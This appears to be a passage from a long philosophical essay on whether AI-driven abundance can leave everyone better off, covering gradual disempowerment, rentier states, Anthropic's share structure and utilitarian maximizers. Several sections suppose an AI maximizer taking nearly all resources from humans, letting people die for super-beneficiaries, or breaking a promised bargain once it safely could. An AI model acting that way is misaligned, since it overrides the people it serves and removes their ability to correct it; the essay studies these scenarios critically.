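*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Duvenaud, 2025) is the best-known account of how the problem could spread from a single bargain to a whole society. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they cannot run without them. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but this works better when the institutions need them.

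In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies cater to ordinary people because those people have money to spend, and most of them earn it by working. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, companies would instead cater to whoever had money.

States depend on citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. AI could supply the revenue and do these jobs. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or even wider elites, and so keep a larger share of national output.

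Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas that badly harmed the people who held them have tended to disappear, because the communities that adopted them failed. Once AI systems can produce and spread ideas by themselves, an ideology could keep spreading even if its human followers fared badly.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any person or machine planning it. Companies and countries that keep people in charge may lose out to those that don't, and the companies that profit can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. People may also notice too late. In the bargaining example, the worker is better off than before AI until the owner can produce 905 alone, so she has little reason to protest while a protest would still work. Kulveit and colleagues also sketch a path on which wages rise for years and then collapse shortly before full automation.

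They distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, as Omar outbid Ruth for land. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but lose influence over the economy and the state. Defenders of the abundance argument can dismiss the first outcome as a case where Delivery fails. The second is harder to dismiss, because everyone could have more money than today and still be unable to affect what happens next.

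Redistribution makes the loss of leverage harder to solve. A government that taxes AI and pays everyone an income gains leverage over people who depend on the payment, while those people lose the leverage they had as taxpayers. Duvenaud adds that recipients would compete for shares of a fixed budget, so each would have a reason to want the others to have less influence. He also expects governments to restrict protest, since a large jobless population would have the time and motive to disrupt daily life.

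New kinds of work might not give people leverage either. In *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, Fernando Borretti imagines that people displaced by AI find pleasant jobs as fitness instructors, craft brewers and podcasters. They might earn a good living, but if they all went on strike, factories and deliveries would carry on. Borretti argues that an unarmed group has a say only if it can coordinate to withhold work that others need. Services make up about 80 percent of France's output, yet strikes in the remaining fifth can paralyse the country.

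### What oil states can tell us

Some governments already live on income that depends little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and many believe that oil money makes governments less accountable. In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended the comparison to AI and called the problem "the intelligence curse". They argue that governments and companies that get their income from AI will have less reason to invest in ordinary people.

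*Position* overstates the comparison when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens are prosperous by world standards but cannot vote their rulers out. Saudi Arabia is therefore a better illustration of relative disempowerment, since the state distributes some of its wealth and keeps control.

Oil wealth and democracy can coexist, as they do in Norway, which was already a stable democracy with strong unions and courts when it discovered its large North Sea oil reserves in 1969. Researchers disagree about whether resource wealth generally harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that, over the long run, countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments in producing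 countries took over revenue that had been going to foreign companies. If they are right, the effect of resource wealth depends largely on who controls the income and what institutions exist before it arrives.

AI may also weaken people's bargaining power more than oil does, because even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and staff its army. It can hire foreigners for many jobs, but it still needs human cooperation.

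### Pensioners, constitutions and other replies

In most democracies, nobody proposes taking away retired people's votes or savings, even though they do not work. Borretti considers this the most likely reason that the prediction of disempowerment could be wrong. Older voters in Western countries have great political influence, though many have no jobs, because the people with jobs and weapons prefer stability. Rights may similarly outlast the conditions that produced them.

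But pensioners have advantages that a permanently jobless population might lack. Workers protect pensions partly for their own sake, because they expect to retire and have retired parents. The owners of AI would not expect to become jobless workers, although some would have jobless friends and relatives. People who depend on a pension or dividends also can't earn back lost savings the way a worker can.

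Constitutions can help with the commitment problem by making rights hard to repeal and giving courts the power to enforce them. They also help people resist together. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that a constitution defines which government acts citizens should all treat as violations, so that each can expect others to resist too. This coordination helps less if resistance no longer threatens the government. One project Duvenaud mentions would treat the principles built into AI systems as seriously as national constitutions. Automated police and soldiers that reliably refused unlawful orders could replace the protection that human refusal provides now, but whoever trained them would have to want them to refuse.

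Davidson (2025) gives the fullest critique in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages may disappear but denies that people in general would lose economic power to AI. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Owners can also have AI advisers invest for them and warn them of threats to their position. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials, unless AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend. He considers extreme concentration about ten times as likely as all humans losing power while AI does what its developers want.

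This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but it does not help the abundance argument. If a few people gain power and most lose it, the outcome looks more like the sacrifice described in the objection to utilitarianism than if everybody lost power together. Davidson also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, with help from AI. That is plausible as long as those who notice the problem still have some means of correcting it.

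*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes depending on AI from losing power to it, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of recovering their influence.

Another critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), considers forecasts like Kulveit and colleagues' "rather unlikely", partly because they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Wars, shortages or political opposition could slow AI down. But the strong form of Size also assumes decades of rapid progress, so a defender of the abundance argument cannot easily use this objection. An interruption that preserved people's leverage would probably postpone the abundance too.

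### Wealth without votes at Anthropic

Some of these replies rely on spreading the ownership of capital, but owning shares in a company need not bring any control over it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a report for Fortune, describes a single Anthropic share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. This share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide but no right to any profits, and issuing more stock cannot dilute its voting power.

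Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and could give away 98 percent without losing a say over that share. Together they own about 10 percent of the company, according to Lichtenberg's figures. Keeping the pledge would reduce their stake to about 2 percent without changing their majority of the vote.

The founders' power has limits:

- A trust elects four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company.
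- If most of the founders cannot agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares.
- The special share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the company that holds it for 90 days.
- Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the company, as a public benefit corporation, to balancing shareholders' interests against those of other people it affects and its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

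These safeguards are also limited. The founders helped choose the first trustees. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Changing the structure requires agreement from several parties, which protects both the safeguards and the founders' position. The public will not gain full control when the special share lapses. *Who controls powerful AI?* (Reuters, via KSL, October 2026) reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for outsiders to replace the board quickly.

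The arrangement may serve the public well. It is meant to shield safety decisions from investors who want quick profits, and nobody has to buy the shares. It also took no votes from ordinary people, who had none in Anthropic before. But it shows that a very large transfer of wealth can leave control unchanged. Anthropic has put about 5 percent of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund, in shares that generally carry no votes. If a government gave every citizen shares of that kind, they would receive a growing income from companies whose decisions they could not influence.

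Formal control may also give less power than it seems to. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The employees had no legal right to overrule the board, but the company needed them. If AI had been able to do their work, their threat would have given them much less leverage.

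### The well-treated dependant

Suppose the owner in the bargaining example is generous and pays the worker 200 a year, four times what she had before AI. The owner never threatens to stop, but could stop at any time. Some philosophers think the worker has lost something even if the payments last for the rest of her life.

Philip Pettit gives the best-known defence of this view in *Republicanism* (1997). He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices without being answerable to you. Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is not free, even if the master never interferes, because he could interfere whenever he liked. On a more familiar account, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, so this slave would be free. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit uses the example of Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her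 husband Torvald adores her and lets her do almost anything she wants, but she still depends on his permission.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so they see little loss of freedom if a master will almost certainly never interfere. They can still explain why most dependants are less free than they appear, since most must flatter the person they depend on and avoid giving offence. Pettit thinks this misses the wrong in the relationship, which is that the master has the power to interfere at all.

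A utilitarian who cares only about welfare would side with Carter and Kramer, and would count anxiety, flattery and the risk of losing the income as harms. Even so, dependence can leave the worker better off. On the logarithmic scale from earlier sections, 200 is two doublings above her old 50 and 12.5 is two halvings below it, so the possible gain and loss are equal. Her prospects are therefore better than before AI if she can expect to receive the money more than half the time. Over forty years, she can expect this if the chance of the owner stopping for good is below about 4 percent a year. A critic who accepts Pettit's view would say that she has lost her independence even if that chance is zero.

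So Measure is in doubt here even though the worker, unlike Ruth in the land model, can consume more of everything. She has lost the standing to insist on that consumption. A utilitarian could add non-domination to the list of things that make a life go well, but would then have to say how much money makes up for losing it.

### Control over one's own life

If we measure each person's influence over a collective decision as a fraction of the total, the fractions must add up to one. Whatever AI does for the economy, one person's share can rise only if someone else's falls, so a Pareto improvement in shares of control is impossible, although everyone could keep the share they have. When control passes to AI systems that no one directs, every human share can fall at once.

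Most people may not mind a smaller share, however. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people would much rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and otherwise none. One person's gain in control over their own life need not be another's loss. With more money, better health and more free time, Ruth and Omar could both decide more about how they live. For this reason, Bostrom and colleagues favour guaranteeing individuals some power or a set of inalienable rights.

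This reply deals with much of the loss. Few people have ever had a noticeable influence on national policy, and many would happily trade their tiny share for a secure and comfortable life. But some private choices depend on collective ones. Ruth cannot choose to live in a quiet town if others decide to build a data centre next to it, and she cannot keep her guaranteed rights if nobody can enforce them against the government.

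Drexler claims in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that technology can make defence stable even when resources are very unequal, so that one party's wealth need not threaten a weaker party's security. After a 90–10 split, for instance, the party with the smaller share could hold out against an all-out attack if breaking through its defences took more than nine times the resources needed to build them. Drexler leaves the argument for this claim to other work and says the question needs further investigation.

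If he is right, a small country could keep what it had even beside a very rich neighbour, and its citizens would have less to fear from abroad. The same technology would do less for a citizen who depends on her own government for income and protection. She has no defences of her own, and a state that can hold off a much richer rival can probably resist its own population too.

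## What a maximizer would choose when resources are vast

Suppose a maximizer ends up with all the power. Nobody could force it to share, but it would want nothing for itself and would weigh everyone's welfare equally. According to Choice, the fourth premise of the abundance argument, it would pick an outcome in which everyone gains. Whether this premise is true depends on who can benefit from the resources and how quickly the benefits level off. Three cases are simple enough to solve exactly, and they give very different answers.

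### Dividing wealth among people who are alike

In a fixed population where everyone's welfare is the logarithm of what they consume, a maximizer that can move resources between people without loss divides everything equally, as with Drexler's two parties. It does so because an extra unit adds only about 1/*y* to the welfare of someone who already consumes *y*.

If output grew a thousandfold and were divided equally, only people who began with more than 1,000 times the average income would lose. World output in 2026 is about $15,000 per person, so the dividing line would be roughly $15 million a year. A billionaire who earns 5 percent on $1 billion would lose about 70 percent of that income and still be very rich, though Nozick would object to taking it.

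With enough growth, the abundance argument succeeds here. The same reasoning works for any welfare curve that keeps flattening, provided everyone has the same curve.

### A claimant whose returns never diminish

Add one claimant whose returns are linear, gaining *a* units of welfare from every unit of resources, however many it already has. Set each ordinary person's consumption today at 1. The maximizer gives a person more only while the next unit does more good there than with the claimant, which means while 1/*y* is greater than *a*. It therefore stops at

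*y* = 1/*a*

Total resources do not appear in the formula. If *a* is 100, each person's share falls by 99 percent, to 0.01, and the claimant gets the rest. On today's average of $15,000 a year, that would leave each person $150, so most people would die.

The maximizer could spare them by letting each keep 1 instead of 0.01. Each person would gain 4.6 units of welfare (ln 1 − ln 0.01) from the extra 0.99, while the claimant would have gained 99 units from it. Sparing each person therefore lowers total welfare by about 94 units, whatever the size of the economy.

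| Resources per person, today = 1 | Each person gets | Highest possible total, per person | Cost of sparing each person | Cost as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 994 | 94 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99,994 | 94 | 0.09% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 100 million | 94 | 0.00009% |

A maximizer always picks the largest total, so it would sacrifice people even when sparing them would lower the total by only 94 units, as in the last row. An agent that spares people because doing so lowers the total so little is following some other rule.

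The outcome depends on the claimant's efficiency, *a*. If *a* were 1, people would keep what they have. If it were 0.01, their consumption would rise to 100 times today's level before the claimant took all further growth.

Nozick imagined such a claimant in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* and called it a utility monster. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, prefer the term "super-beneficiary", for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They think conscious AI systems could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. A digital mind might feel more intense pleasure than a human brain allows, or run fast enough to fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Running faster takes more hardware, but the amount of experience would grow almost in proportion to the hardware until speeds approach the limits of technology.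 In one of their illustrations, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as much life for the same energy, so 100 is not an outlandish value for *a*.

Others doubt that anyone will build such minds soon. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how much of all digital minds' welfare would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5 percent, and the most common was zero. Many respondents thought that ten years was too short, or saw little commercial reason to create such minds. However, many ordinary digital minds could take the place of one enormous mind in the formula, and the survey question does not cover that possibility.

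A human whose selfish desires never level off could also be a claimant of this kind. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the examples of someone who wants 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000, someone who wants to own galaxies as collector's items, and someone who wants more and more shrines to his own image. They expect a very rich society to spend most of its resources on the desires that level off most slowly, because it soon satisfies the rest. A maximizer would count the shrines only if getting what you want is enough to make you better off, which many utilitarians deny. The copies are harder to dismiss because each would be happy.

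### When the maximizer can create people

So far the population has been fixed. Suppose instead that the maximizer can create people, and that each person's welfare is ln(*y*/*c*), where *c* is the level of consumption at which life is just worth living. With total resources *R*, it can support *R*/*y* people, so total welfare is

(*R*/*y*) × ln(*y*/*c*)

Giving each person more makes their lives better but leaves room for fewer of them. If *R* is 1,000 times *c*, the possibilities look like this:

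| Consumption per person | Number of people | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2*c* | 500 | 0.69 | 347 |
| 2.72*c* | 368 | 1 | 368 |
| 5*c* | 200 | 1.61 | 322 |
| 10*c* | 100 | 2.30 | 230 |
| 100*c* | 10 | 4.61 | 46 |

The total is largest when each person consumes about 2.72*c* (the exact multiple is *e*, the base of natural logarithms). The maximizer uses all growth in *R* to add people, so if *R* doubles, the population doubles and each person still consumes about 2.72*c*.

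If *c* is $1,000 a year, for example, then after thousandfold growth the maximizer would want about 46 trillion people, each living on around $2,700 a year. Ruth, who has $30,000, would lose 91 percent of it. Her welfare would fall by 2.4 units, and the money she lost would support ten new people with one unit of welfare each.

Nakano and Nishimura (2024), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, find the same pattern when the additional people are later generations. In one example, a planner has 150 units of a resource that does not grow, and a generation that consumes one unit adds nothing to the total. The best plan spreads the stock over 55 generations, at about 2.73 units each. They conclude that if output can grow and all generations count equally, the current generation has to make "the ultimate sacrifice" for later ones.

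Derek Parfit made a related problem famous as the Repugnant Conclusion. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) defines it as the claim that for any population of very happy people, there is a better one in which everyone's welfare is barely above zero. A maximizer with limited resources would not choose such a population, because lives at barely more than *c* add almost nothing.

One remedy is to count a new life as improving the world only if its welfare exceeds some critical level above zero. In the model, a critical level of *k* raises consumption from 2.72*c* to 2.72*c* × *eᵏ*. People are better off, but their consumption still doesn't depend on total resources. For Ruth to keep her $30,000, *k* would have to be 2.4. Adding anyone who lived on less than about $11,000 a year would then count as making the world worse, even if that person was very glad to be alive.

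Total welfare can also rise in proportion to *R* when each person's welfare levels off, because a maximizer can keep creating people. Suppose that digital minds need less than humans do for the same welfare. The resources that keep Ruth at a given level could then keep more than one digital mind there, so a maximizer would let her die and replace her. In the model, needing 1 percent less is enough, if we leave out the fear and grief this would cause. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, we ought similarly to transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries that already exist and "let humanity perish" once we are no longer useful.

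### The 99.99 percent compromise

Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend that. They compare three ways of dividing the resources of an extremely rich future:

| Humans get | Super-beneficiaries get | By total welfare | For humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Far below the best | The best |
| 0% | 100% | The best | A disaster |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps over 90% as good as the best |

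The last option looks nearly ideal to both sides, because 0.01 percent of astronomically large resources is still a great deal. But if resources grew less than 10,000-fold, that share would leave people poorer than they are now.

The 90 percent figure also holds only if human desires level off quickly. Suppose resources grow a millionfold, so that 0.01 percent of them gives people 100 times what they have today. On the logarithmic scale, people then gain only a third of the welfare they would gain by taking everything (ln 100 / ln 1,000,000). Resources would have to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰ for that fraction to reach 90 percent. If welfare has an upper limit, as in the capped version of Drexler's two-party case, the fraction is 99 percent after millionfold growth.

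A maximizer would still prefer to give humans nothing. Bostrom discussed a similar case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI turns the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, killing everyone. He suggested leaving the Milky Way to humans and other animals, since a hundred billion galaxies would remain for hedonium. He admitted that preferring this means not putting morality above everything else, but thought it was compatible with giving morality great weight.

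Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, replies that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Defending it by pointing to the other galaxies is like excusing a murder because over seven billion people are still alive. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubts that this argument can justify it. The reply is right about what utilitarianism implies. Sparing a person means giving up 94 units in every row of the earlier table, even though the percentage changes.

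Shulman and Bostrom defend the compromise on grounds other than total welfare. We might be mistaken about morality, people hold different moral views, and sharing helps to avoid conflict. Avoiding conflict could matter to a maximizer too, if people had some power to stop it. Suppose it can accept 99.99 percent of the resources for certain, or try for everything and get nothing if it fails. It should take the deal unless its chance of success is above 99.99 percent. Even a little power to stop it would therefore protect people, but a maximizer sure to win would have no reason to offer them anything.

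Moral uncertainty gives people only limited protection. Suppose the maximizer assigns probability *p* to the claimant's welfare mattering at all and maximizes the expected total. Each person then gets 1/(*p* × *a*). If *a* is 100, people keep what they have when *p* is 1 percent but lose 90 percent of it when *p* is 10 percent. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that, under some ways of handling uncertainty, everything should go to super-beneficiaries even if this is unlikely to be the best use of the resources. They find it more plausible to set some resources aside for existing humans, but that means giving up the rule of multiplying probabilities by stakes.

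They worry most about how to keep the arrangement stable. Digital minds could copy themselves until they vastly outnumbered people, and principles that most people now accept would then favour the digital minds. If the money for a basic income of $40,000 per person had to cover a thousand digital minds for every human, each recipient would get about $40. With equal votes, the digital majority could also change the tax and property laws that protected the human share.

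Shulman and Bostrom suggest either limiting the copying of digital minds or creating a large majority of happy ones who want to uphold the deal. They recognize that designing someone's preferences to secure their consent may be wrong, but point out that programmers must give a digital mind some preferences. A strict maximizer couldn't be relied on to uphold the deal in any case, since it would see the human share as a waste of resources.

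### Trading with people who want something else

A bargain between humans and a maximizer would be a moral trade. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines this as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice, and both think the world is better for it.

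Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the same kind of bargain on a larger scale. People with ordinary moral views could build their ideal society in the Milky Way while total utilitarians filled the other galaxies with as much welfare as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) similarly argues that satisfying people who mainly want humanity to survive should take only a small share of the cosmos's resources.

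Such trades work best when one side is easily satisfied or the two sides want different things. If two groups both have linear returns and each has its own idea of the most valuable use of matter, each would do about as well by keeping its own resources as by making a deal. Some agents might prefer to gamble. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that thinks a happy brain's value rises with the square of its size. To this agent, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so it would rather take a 50 percent chance of getting everything than a guaranteed half.

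The timing of a bargain also matters. Some people want certain things very much at first, but once they have enough of them, they value each additional amount of resources equally. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a bargain made today might need few resources to satisfy such people, because it would give them the things they want most. If the bargain came after they were rich, only their linear desires would be left, and these have no natural limit.

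Enforcement is a particular problem with a maximizer. Ord notes that under most theories that judge acts only by their results, it is wrong to keep one's side of a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it would not damage anyone's reputation. A maximizer that had promised humanity 0.01 percent should therefore take that share back as soon as it safely could. Tomasik adds that compromises reflect power, whatever the parties think about equality, so people with nothing to offer or withhold cannot expect much from moral trade.

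Knowing what other people care about also lets someone threaten them. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. People with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves and could lose most of their resources to those who do. If it is easier to create suffering than enough happiness to make up for it, carrying out even a few threats could cancel much of the good in a rich future. Ord sees a milder version of the problem in ordinary moral trade, since somebody might start eating meat hoping that others would pay him to stop.

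### Changing what the maximizer counts

Utilitarians who dislike these results can revise the theory, for example by setting an upper limit on value. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* classifies risk-neutral total utilitarianism as an unbounded view, on which more happy people always make the world better. If value also rises in proportion to resources, a mostly great future has to use almost all of them. *No easy eutopia* argues that most plausible views are hard to satisfy, bounded or not, even though a bounded view seems to leave more room for sharing.

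To change the maximizer's choice, an upper limit on value has to apply separately to the claimant who was taking everything, not just to the total. If the value of the total approached a limit without ever reaching it, more welfare would always be slightly better, and the maximizer would choose exactly as before. Suppose instead that *x* units of resources in the claimant's hands contribute 100*x*/(1 + *x*/*S*), which can never exceed 100*S*. The first unit is still worth 100, but once the claimant has 9*S*, the next is worth only 1, and people keep what they have today. Further growth benefits everyone. When the claimant has 99*S*, the next unit is worth 0.01, and each person gets 100 times what they have today.

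If the claimant's welfare levels off like this, a utilitarian can accept the formula without giving anything up. But if the claimant is a growing population of equally happy minds, the formula gives each new mind less weight because others already exist. That conflicts with the utilitarian commitment to count everyone's well-being equally.

A person-affecting view has a different drawback. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized its basic idea by saying that morality is about making people happy, "not making happy people". If we have no moral reason to create anyone, a maximizer has no reason to replace Ruth with ten new people. It also has a reason not to create super-beneficiaries that would harm people who already exist. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that in its strict form the view gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. The view also protects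 people only until somebody creates the digital minds, because their welfare then counts like anyone else's. An existing digital mind could get near-linear returns just by running faster, without anyone creating a new person.

A weaker version gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. If their welfare counts *w* times as much, each of them gets *w*/*a* times what they have today. If *a* is 100, *w* must also be 100 for them to keep what they have, and even then all the growth goes to the claimant.

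The simplest revision is to have the maximizer produce as much total welfare as it can without letting any existing person fall below a guaranteed floor. A floor set at today's consumption requires 94 units per person and leaves nobody worse off than today. After thousandfold growth, a floor ten times as high would require about 1 percent of the total. A government could build such a floor into law, and developers might be able to build it into an AI system.

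The utilitarian then has to justify the floor. If the reason is that people cooperate better when they feel secure, it no longer applies once nobody needs their cooperation. If the reason is that nobody may push Ruth below the floor however much others would gain, the floor works like one of Nozick's side constraints, and that constraint protects her, not the maximizing. The floor also doesn't give her a share of the growth. A maximizer with linear claimants to serve would keep her exactly at the minimum, so how well she lives depends on how high somebody sets it.

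## Better off compared with what

Relevance, the fifth premise of the abundance argument, implies that the sacrifice objection would not apply if everyone were guaranteed at least today's level of consumption. But Relevance assumes that only a loss compared with the present counts as a sacrifice.

Suppose Ruth and Omar each have a welfare of 10 today, and AI makes two futures possible:

| | Ruth | Omar | Total |
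|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Option A | 20 | 400 | 420 |
| Option B | 200 | 210 | 410 |

Both options are Pareto improvements on today. A maximizer picks A because its total welfare is higher, though only by 10 (420 against 410). Ruth's welfare doubles under A, but she ends up 180 below where B would have put her. Whether the maximizer has sacrificed her depends on whether we compare A with today or with B.

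### Four baselines

We could compare Ruth's position with the present, with the future she would have had without AI, with the best option available for her, or with a fair share. Suppose that ordinary growth would have brought each of them to 25 by the same date, and that a fair share is half of whatever total an option produces. The two options then give these gains and losses:

| Compared with | Ruth under A | Omar under A | Ruth under B | Omar under B |
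|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present (10 each) | +10 | +390 | +190 | +200 |
| The future without AI (25 each) | −5 | +375 | +175 | +185 |
| Each person's best option (Ruth 200, Omar 400) | −180 | 0 | 0 | −190 |
| Half the total (210 under A, 205 under B) | −190 | +190 | −5 | +5 |

Relevance looks only at the top row, where nobody loses.

The present is the easiest baseline to observe, but it gives odd results over time. Suppose the maximizer adopts B on Monday and switches to A on Tuesday. Ruth falls from 200 to 20, which anyone would call a sacrifice. If the maximizer adopts A straight away, she ends up with the same 20, but she hasn't been sacrificed by the present baseline. A defender of this baseline can reply that losing something hurts more than never having had it, as the research Goodin cites suggests. That difference matters for a home or a career, but hardly for one day of wealth.

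The defender also has to say which date people's gains are measured from. If the baseline stays fixed at 2026, a maximizer in 2060 could take 99 percent of the income of someone who has become a hundred times richer, because that person would still have their 2026 income. If the baseline rises as people gain, no one can ever be made worse off than they already are, and a maximizer would break that rule as soon as its best option changed, for example when new digital minds arrived.

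Without AI, people could end up richer or poorer than they are today. At 2 percent growth a year, an income of $30,000 becomes about $54,000 after thirty years. Someone who earns $45,000 by then with AI is richer than before but poorer than she would have been without it. A worker whose trade was already dying might earn less than she does today and still be better off than she would have been without AI. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so people on either side can pick the forecast that suits them.

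### Why more wealth does not end the conflict

If two options on the Pareto frontier differ in anyone's welfare, each option leaves somebody worse off than the other would. If nobody were worse off in the second than in the first, somebody would be better off in it. The second would then be a Pareto improvement on the first, so the first would not be on the frontier. The same reasoning shows that somebody must be worse off in the first than in the second.

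This holds however rich everyone is. If every figure in the example were a million times larger, Ruth would be 180 million worse off under A than under B, and Omar would be 190 million worse off under B than under A. Even if growth leaves nobody worse off than today, it cannot give each person their favourite point on the frontier.

If it were always wrong to deny someone a larger gain, every choice between A and B would wrong somebody. A critic who uses the best-option baseline therefore needs a way to compare Ruth's complaint with Omar's.

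### Justifying a choice to each person

Thomas Nagel's 1977 lecture *The Justification of Equality* treats utilitarianism, individual rights and egalitarianism as rival ways of giving equal weight to each person's point of view. Utilitarianism resembles majority rule, except that each person's vote is weighted by the size of their interests. Omar's 190 votes for A beat Ruth's 180 for B, and she may get very little even though her votes were counted. Rights work more like a limited veto. Nagel himself proposes looking for the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable.

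In an earlier book, Nagel considered a stricter idea, that "there can be no interpersonal compensation for sacrifice". As McKerlie (1988) quotes him in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, this idea permits benefiting the better off only when those below them lose nothing. Moving from B to A fails that test. McKerlie points out that Nagel doesn't explain how a ban on trading one person's loss against another's gain leads to priority for the worst off.

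C. S. Lewis gave one reason to be suspicious of totals. As Steuwer recounts, Lewis argued in 1940 that when two people have equally bad toothaches, nobody has a toothache twice as bad. Likewise, nobody experiences the net gain of 10 that decides between A and B. Lewis concluded that all the suffering in the universe is no greater than the most one person can suffer, which hardly anyone accepts.

T. M. Scanlon built a theory on justification to each person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his test is that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any principles "that no one could reasonably reject". Voorhoeve's *Should Losses Count?* examines one way to make this idea precise, called the Complaint Model. A person's complaint against an option is larger the further the option falls short of the one that is best for her, and the worse off it would leave her. The model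 selects the option against which the largest individual complaint is smallest, and it gives the status quo no special standing.

To give extra weight to people at low levels, Voorhoeve converts welfare into moral value with a curve that flattens as welfare rises, and uses the square root as an illustration. It changes the result here:

| | Ruth's complaint against A | Omar's complaint against B | Chosen option |
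|---|---|---|---|
| Plain differences in welfare | 180 | 190 | A |
| Differences in square roots | 9.7 | 5.5 | B |

If complaints are measured by plain differences, the model always gives the same answer as maximizing the total when there are two people and two options. Here, the extra weight on low levels is what protects Ruth. She would also have the largest complaint if A's benefits were spread across many people. Suppose nineteen others would each gain 10 from choosing A over B, while she would lose 180. The total would still be 10 higher under A, but her complaint would be far larger than anyone else's.

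Voorhoeve rejects the model because of cases like this one. On a circular island, 900 people have a disease that worsens by the same amount every day until a driver brings them the treatment. The driver can take one road and reach the first patient on day 1 and the last on day 900, or take the other and reach that last patient on day 2 and the rest, in order, from day 3 to day 901. The second road shortens one person's wait by 898 days and lengthens everyone else's by two. Under the model, the driver should take the second road, even though, when the waits are ranked from shortest to longest, each is a day longer than its counterpart on the first road.

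An AI economy could produce cases of this kind. Suppose a project would raise its owner's welfare from 1,000 to 10,000 and lower the welfare of 10,000 other people from 100 to 99 each. A maximizer would reject the project, because the others lose 10,000 in total and the owner gains 9,000. Under the Complaint Model, the project would go ahead, even if we measure complaints using square roots of welfare, because the owner has a complaint of 68 against stopping the project and each of the others has a complaint of only 0.05 against it. Adding up the complaints would fix this, but Voorhoeve argues that a model that adds them either keeps its original problem or turns into prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarianism favors B in our example (28.6 against 24.5, adding square roots of welfare), but it does so by adding up benefits across people.

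In *Inequality* (1993), Larry Temkin compares people with one another rather than with what they could have had. He thinks someone who is worse off than others through no fault of her own has a complaint, which we might measure against the average or against the best-off person. Today Ruth has no complaint. Under A she falls 190 short of the average and 380 short of Omar, so a change that doubles her welfare also gives her a complaint. Temkin holds that a situation can be worse in some respect even if it is worse for nobody. He argues that something would be wrong if the wicked flourished more than the good, even if no alternative would make anyone better off.

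### Rawls's benchmark and Cohen's objection

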